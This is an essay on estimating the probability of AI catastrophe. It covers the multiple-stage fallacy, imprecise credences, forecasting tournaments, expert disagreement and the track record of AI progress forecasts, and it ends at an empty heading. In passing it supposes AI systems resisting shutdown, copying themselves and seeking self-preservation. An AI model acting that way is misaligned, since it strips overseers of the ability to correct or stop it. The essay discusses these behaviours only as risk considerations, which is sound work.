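Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a probability by multiplying together the probabilities of a list of steps tend to get a figure that is far too low. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains that Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, but one surprise proves little, since things with a 2% chance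 sometimes happen. Silver's method is better evidence against the forecast. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three objections to such estimates.

One mistake is to estimate the chance of each step without taking the earlier steps into account. A candidate who has won five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and then 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, he would have had a 14% chance overall. Similarly, if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, we would have learned that our safeguards were worse than we thought. Carlsmith made each of his estimates conditional on the earlier steps, but he warned that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe by then.

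*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is more exposed to this objection, because its simulations drew each answer independently. Its author conceded that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the two-step example, if both steps always have the same probability, the chance of catastrophe rises from 25% to 49%, and only half of the cases are below 1%. Correlation can also lower the risk. If one step is at 99% whenever the other is at 1%, the chance is 0.99% in every case. For AI, positive correlation seems more plausible, because a common cause such as very high capability could make several steps more likely at once.

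Yudkowsky also objects that people treat steps as necessary when there are other routes to the same result. Carlsmith accepted this and called his total a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his list, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than a strong incentive. Routes that don't involve power-seeking add more risk. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%.

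The survey shows how much a list of steps can leave out. One step was that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, and respondents gave this an average probability of 62.5%. The calculation excludes the other 37.5%, where someone does give it such a task, because the essay counts only catastrophes in which AI is out of control. As a result, the essay's estimate falls when respondents become more worried about misuse.

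His remaining objection is that people avoid extreme numbers, so anyone who wants a low total can get one by adding steps. If six steps should each get 90% but a cautious person gives them 75%, the total falls from 53% to 18%. Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing his argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew his six-step answer. Avoiding extreme numbers can also make the total too high. If one step should get 1% and people give it 20%, the total is twenty times too high.

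In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but considered that number "much too low".

None of this makes it wrong to multiply. Jeff Kaufman had used a list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death would one day be revived. Yudkowsky called this a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, knew of no other likely route, and had been hoping for a high answer. He defends the method because it makes people think about everything that has to go right. He adds that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that this works better than guessing the total directly. But a business can count how many customers reach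 each stage, and nobody has counts like that for AI catastrophes.

People who refuse to multiply probabilities also make mistakes. If ten independent locks each open 90% of the time, all ten will open together only about 35% of the time, and many people would guess a much higher figure.

Pessimists can misuse lists in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one occurring, but if each deserves only 1%, that chance is below 10%. In a dialogue in *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist imagines two dozen things changing once AI is too powerful to correct, and doubts that people could deal with all of them at the first attempt. An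 optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, applied to the chance of success. The optimist may well be right. If people had an independent 95% chance of coping with each change, they would cope with all 24 only 29% of the time, but one good method might take care of most of them together.

### Sempere's discount

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere writes that he feels social pressure in his circle to accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method is biased. He thinks a list of steps could also produce a low estimate because a catastrophe really does need many things to go wrong. Since we don't know which explanation is right, he would give some weight to each.

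He also distrusts long chains of reasoning about AI because the concepts in them are imprecise. Much of the early work he read described an ideal reasoning machine, or a greatly improved version of an old program called Eurisko. Today's systems work differently, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply to them. He compares such reasoning to the case for a land value tax. In theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions, because nobody can make more land, but measuring the value of each plot can introduce inefficiencies.

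This is a good reason to distrust a chain of steps that ends in either near-certain doom or near-certain safety, since both kinds rely on terms like "aligned" and "power-seeking". The discount should therefore lower very high estimates and raise very low ones.

Sempere's other reason is that a small, clever community has spent years developing the case for worry, and he knows of no community that has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the case for worry absurd usually go off to work on something else, so the strongest objections may never get written down. A member of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where the defenders have an answer to every common objection partly because few people oppose them full-time. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, since he discussed AI risk mostly with people who already took it seriously.

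The imbalance has probably shrunk now that critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have developed detailed arguments. It was a fair reason to be less impressed when one side seemed to win every debate, but we can't tell from it how much less impressed to be. It also doesn't weaken evidence that doesn't come from debates, such as measurements of what AI can do.

Sempere's discount is mainly aimed at people who put the chance of catastrophe within their lifetimes at 70% or 80%. His own estimate is about 10%, twice what Carlsmith originally reported. He gives only about a 40% chance that people will be able to build Carlsmith's kind of system by 2070. If all of his 10% comes from such systems, his estimates imply a one in four chance of catastrophe once people can build them, compared with about one in thirteen on Carlsmith's original numbers.

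## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called *p(doom)*, vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Hinton has also called 10% "not unreasonable", so even one person's estimate can vary a lot. People also mean different things by "doom", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

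Nobody can currently justify a precise probability of AI catastrophe, but estimates closest to 0% and 100% are the hardest to defend.

### No past cases and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of the probabilities given for AI catastrophe. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI.

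Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI has no reference class that could justify a probability. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether humans will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. An AI catastrophe depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

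The only remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and point out that they differ by orders of magnitude.

They object to governments using these probabilities to justify restricting people's freedom. They think a government owes people an explanation for such restrictions, and that it can't explain a number the forecaster can't explain either. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if researchers or companies do so. They also admit that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree, since there is never one clearly correct reference class.

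### The persuasion tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best attempt so far to collect such judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with superforecasters and with experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Participants wrote their forecasts and reasons, then tried to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts.

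Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave one close to zero. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the same people might answer differently now.

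Doubts about how capable AI will become don't explain the superforecasters' low figure of 0.38%. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled it when they assumed that people would build artificial general intelligence, or AI with a similarly large impact, by 2070. But four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

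Hardly anyone in the tournament changed their mind, even though participants could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they were trying to confirm what they already believed, on a question where events were unlikely to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

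The sample may also have been unusual. Commenters on the institute's announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, and only 9% of the superforecasters had. The commenters also discuss a separate public survey in which people estimated risks about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the question's format probably affected the tournament's forecasters much less, since they were more used to probabilities and many had already thought about the risks.

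None of this would have surprised the organisers. Some months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing existential-risk forecasts that people can act on.

### Could a track record decide?

Forecasters who can't explain their numbers might still earn trust by having been right before. But Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting events as rare as an AI catastrophe.

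Imagine two forecasters, Fay and Gus, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. Fay always reports it. Gus does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% risk. Fay is clearly better, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each of them to have a 95% chance that her score shows it. This is for the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

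- If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Fay and Gus disagree about only one event in 100.
- When they disagree, Fay's expected advantage is only about 0.01 points, since Gus loses very little by giving 1% to something that doesn't happen.
- Over all events, her average advantage is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points.
- Luck makes the scores vary from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1. After *N* forecasts, it shifts the average by about √(0.1/*N*).
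- That is comfortably smaller than 0.0001 only when *N* is about 100 million.

With the Brier score, they would need about a trillion.

But this assumes that Fay and Gus forecast different events, so that one of them may get easier questions. If they forecast the same events, they give identical answers 99 times out of 100, and most of the luck cancels out. Between 100,000 and 200,000 forecasts would then be enough.

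A test made up of rare events would be faster still. Suppose Gus assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%, so Gus would start to look too pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

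A stronger objection is that skill at forecasting other questions may not carry over to AI. If someone who had called every election correctly predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would still want evidence. The tournament also gives us little reason to trust experts over superforecasters, or vice versa. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

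### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it can seem safer to guess high.

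They say there are also reasons forecasters might guess too low, but deliberately leave these out. They consider the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People who want to restrict AI therefore have to justify their probabilities and answer the charge of inflating them. One restriction they give as an example is a ban on openly releasing powerful models, which would harm people who benefit from those models.

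This is a reasonable principle about who has to persuade whom before a law passes, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case, even though he may be guilty. Someone who wants to know whether he is guilty should listen to both sides, and someone who wants to know the risk from AI should likewise consider why estimates might be too low as well as too high.

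Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims that need justification. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies that an optimist's estimate would be around 0.015%. As a reader suggested in a comment on the essay, uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones, so being unable to trust a forecast of catastrophe doesn't show that the risk is low.

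They could answer that their main advice doesn't depend on an estimate. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible, but the same reader pointed out that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

Policymakers can't always wait for better numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned about the shuttle before it broke apart in 1986, though they had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. The paper argues that whenever doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because they have nothing else.

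Defenders of explicit probabilities add that the alternative is usually a vague word. "Very unlikely" might mean 2% to one person and one in a million to another, and they could fail to notice the difference. Numbers also show how opinion changes. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still confidently making opposite predictions.

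These are good reasons to state a number if you have one, but they don't show that the number is right, so we still need Hubinger's reasons for his 10%.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

An estimate also has to allow for *model uncertainty*, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

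P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that you think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious people make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked how one kind of lithium would react, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also describe a particle accelerator that ran for five years with a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but ignored the fact that nobody would be here to observe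 it if the Earth had been destroyed.

Some physicists nevertheless quote very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. If there is even a one in a trillion chance that the physics is wrong, 10⁻⁴⁰ is not a reliable estimate of the actual risk. A better defence, which Mangano's analysis also used, is to find several independent arguments for safety, so that one can hold if another fails.

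The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an argument about AI is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 99.5% | 81.6% |

Yudkowsky's 99.5% falls by about 18 percentage points, although this assumes that his argument is probably right. To keep his figure, he would need to be almost certain either that the argument is sound or that AI would kill him even if the argument is unsound.

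The low estimates depend more on what we assume about the flawed case. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is only 0.01%, the 0.1% estimate falls to about 0.08%. Model uncertainty reliably raises only extremely low estimates. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, according to the summary of their forecasts. If there was a 1% chance that they badly misunderstood AI, that figure was right only if the risk in that case was below one in 10,000.

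Nobody can calculate these inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for model uncertainty, but note that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. So the formula gives us a good reason to distrust extreme probabilities, but no way to choose a moderate one.

### A range instead of a number

One response is to hold an *imprecise credence*, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a bag contains 1,000 marbles, and you know only that between 1 and 300 of them are black. The chance of drawing a black one is somewhere between 0.1% and 30%, and you have no evidence for anything more exact. A single figure of about 15% would rely on the principle of indifference again, because it treats every number of black marbles from 1 to 300 as equally likely. That assumption could be wrong, for example if whoever filled the bag preferred white marbles.

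Someone might have the same range, 0.1% to 30%, for extinction by AI within the next decade. This is a more exact form of suspended judgement. She still thinks extinction is less likely than not, because her whole range is below 50%, and she rejects claims that it is nearly certain or practically impossible. But she neither accepts nor rejects Hubinger's claim that the chance is above 10%, because her range includes values on both sides of that figure.

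She also has to justify the ends of her range, such as why it starts at 0.1% rather than 0.01%. She can't avoid this by claiming to know nothing and choosing a range from 0% to 100%, because no evidence can change a credence of exactly 0 or 1, so the ends of that range would never move. And a range alone doesn't settle what to do, since a policy may be worthwhile at 30% but not at 0.1%.

Evidence can raise someone's range of probabilities for extinction without narrowing it. Suppose her range is 0.1% to 30%, and researchers discover something that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. This multiplies the odds at both ends by ten, so her range becomes about 1% to 81%.

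Evidence can narrow the range of estimates only by undermining the reasoning behind one end of it. An estimate of 0.1% might make sense if AI remains a tool that people can switch off, and 30% if it develops goals of its own. If advanced systems repeatedly resisted shutdown in realistic conditions, the low end would become hard to defend. If researchers found a reliable way to check what an AI is trying to do, and the systems they checked turned out to be harmless, a forecaster could lower the high end.

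### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their forecasts had changed.

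Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. So these sceptics' doubts didn't depend on AI capabilities staying limited. But they expected AI to take much longer to go far beyond humans in everything than the worried group did. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

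They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

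The two groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, averaged over the possible answers, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of harm, such as AI seeking power or helping to develop lethal technology, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment. Many advances in AI capabilities would hardly change either group's mind. Learning how capable AI can become would therefore remove only part of their disagreement.

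The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers the simpler explanation that many sceptics may not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might be unable to control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with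 very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods of supervising AI that is more capable than people, were less likely than the others to agree that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly (15% compared with 41%).

This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. People who can explain what a Saturn return is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, partly because believers are more likely to study it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also had only a modest correlation (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in safety may have been keener to reply.

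Even among respondents, opinions were less divided than the two clusters suggest. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Field also asked his respondents to read a short passage about AI, for most of them a warning about the risks of technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes of reading might be too little to change anyone's mind. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though they spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise their opponents' arguments well.

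## In which direction have forecasts of AI progress been wrong?

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Famous researchers in the 1960s expected human-level machines far too soon, while most forecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasters who looked one year ahead at the start of 2025 predicted AI test scores fairly well, but they expected only about half of what AI companies went on to earn.

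### Forecasts that were too fast

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. When Simon's deadline passed in 1985, no computer could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

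Most of their colleagues were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a 1972 poll that asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, and 44% chose fifty years or more.

An even older forecast relied on a doubling time, as many AI forecasts do today. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and took this as a model for progress in general. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Coal output stopped doubling at that rate long before 2025.

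Self-driving cars also took longer to arrive than forecast. Driving safely in rare situations turned out to be much harder than driving well most of the time. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first taxi service in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin, Texas, each with an employee on board to supervise it. Its competitor Waymo had carried passengers without a driver since 2020, but at first only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

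### Forecasts that were too slow

The clearest underestimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that AI then achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
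| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on language models getting better, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

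The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

AI researchers have also come to think that their earlier forecasts were too slow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In 2022 the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. The median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These are changes of opinion rather than outcomes, and the opinions are not very firm, since rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Müller and Bostrom also note that predictions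 of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, whenever they are made, and in 2023 the median forecast of 2047 was 24 years away.

Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of general AI have moved both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, which would mean roughly 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

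### How *AI 2027* has done

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but faster than the authors' medians by the time they published it.

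In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as its AI 2027 scenario predicted.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
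| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on how one weights the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred 65% because they didn't want computing power to dominate the result.

The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, explaining in a reply to a reader that METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools when the scenario was written.

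During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for human-level AI later. It moved them slightly earlier in August 2026 and much earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI is now making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

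This is a large change to base mainly on one report, especially since outsiders can't check much of its evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some forecasters are overreacting, but also thinks they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported. By November, a scenario that had looked too fast in February looked too slow on one important measure, though nobody can grade its main predictions yet.

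Anthropic made another bold forecast with an earlier deadline, predicting that powerful AI would exist by early 2027. A researcher gave this a chance of about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### Test scores and effects in the world

Forecasters may underrate how well AI will do on tests and overrate how much it will change the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said roughly that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict.

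Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts also had errors in both directions. In 2021 he described what AI would be like over the next five years, and Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027* with him, reviewed the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo got a great deal right, but AI beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came.

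METR's trial is better evidence because it measured an effect directly. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted a larger saving. AI made the programmers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

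That result is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI cut the time needed by 18% for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out work where AI helps most. Some programmers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours alone but only two with AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

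Adoption is easier to measure than productivity. By early 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was writing about 4% of all code changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to METR. But a change can be trivial or wrong, and AI may write more code than a person would to do the same job.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the best test of Patel's idea, a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

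| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

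The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so they didn't consistently underestimate test results. Flaws in the test may partly explain this error. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those had faulty checks that reject correct answers. These faulty problems make up about one in six of the whole test, so even a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers might have scored only about 84%.

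The forecasters expected too much public concern but far too little revenue, so they didn't consistently overrate AI's effects in the world either. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, but this doesn't explain the whole error. Even if they had tripled the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, they would have reached only $19.2 billion. In a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes that she was somewhat too bullish about test scores and much too bearish about revenue, which she describes as the reverse of the usual pattern.

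The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that AI could usefully help people without expert knowledge.

Revenue doesn't show that AI makes its users more productive, though. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and people who make that mistake might pay for a subscription. So Patel's idea could still be right about productivity, even though it is wrong about sales.

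People may have underrated AI most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, whether or not the task is part of a test. A forecaster at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as those in METR's collection if the results were easy and cheap to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that the real factor seems to be around 20. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, AI manages only a half or a third of METR's task length. But these figures are one forecaster's estimates, and the forecasts in the 2025 survey were about right for FrontierMath, where a computer can check every answer.

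### "Expect it sooner than you think"

Moving every forecast date earlier to correct for past underestimates of AI progress makes sense only if the cause of those underestimates still affects forecasts.

In 2020 Cotra published an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world, based on trends in computing. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's explanation of where she went wrong. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, improving by 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while improving by 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

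Someone who knows this can use the higher rate. Bringing the date forward again because Cotra's forecast was too slow would count the same mistake twice, since the higher rate already corrects for it.

Many forecasters have revised their forecasts. The AI Impacts respondents brought their date forward by 13 years, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Always expecting faster progress would have helped people in 2022, made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 worse, and helped again in November 2026.

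The 2025 survey doesn't support the rule either. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast faster progress on tests than people who expected this later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily have been luck.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The result is still a good reason to start with the trend and to demand evidence before departing from it in either direction. A record of errors in both directions also supports widening the range of dates, but not moving the whole range forward.

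### "They have raised false alarms before"

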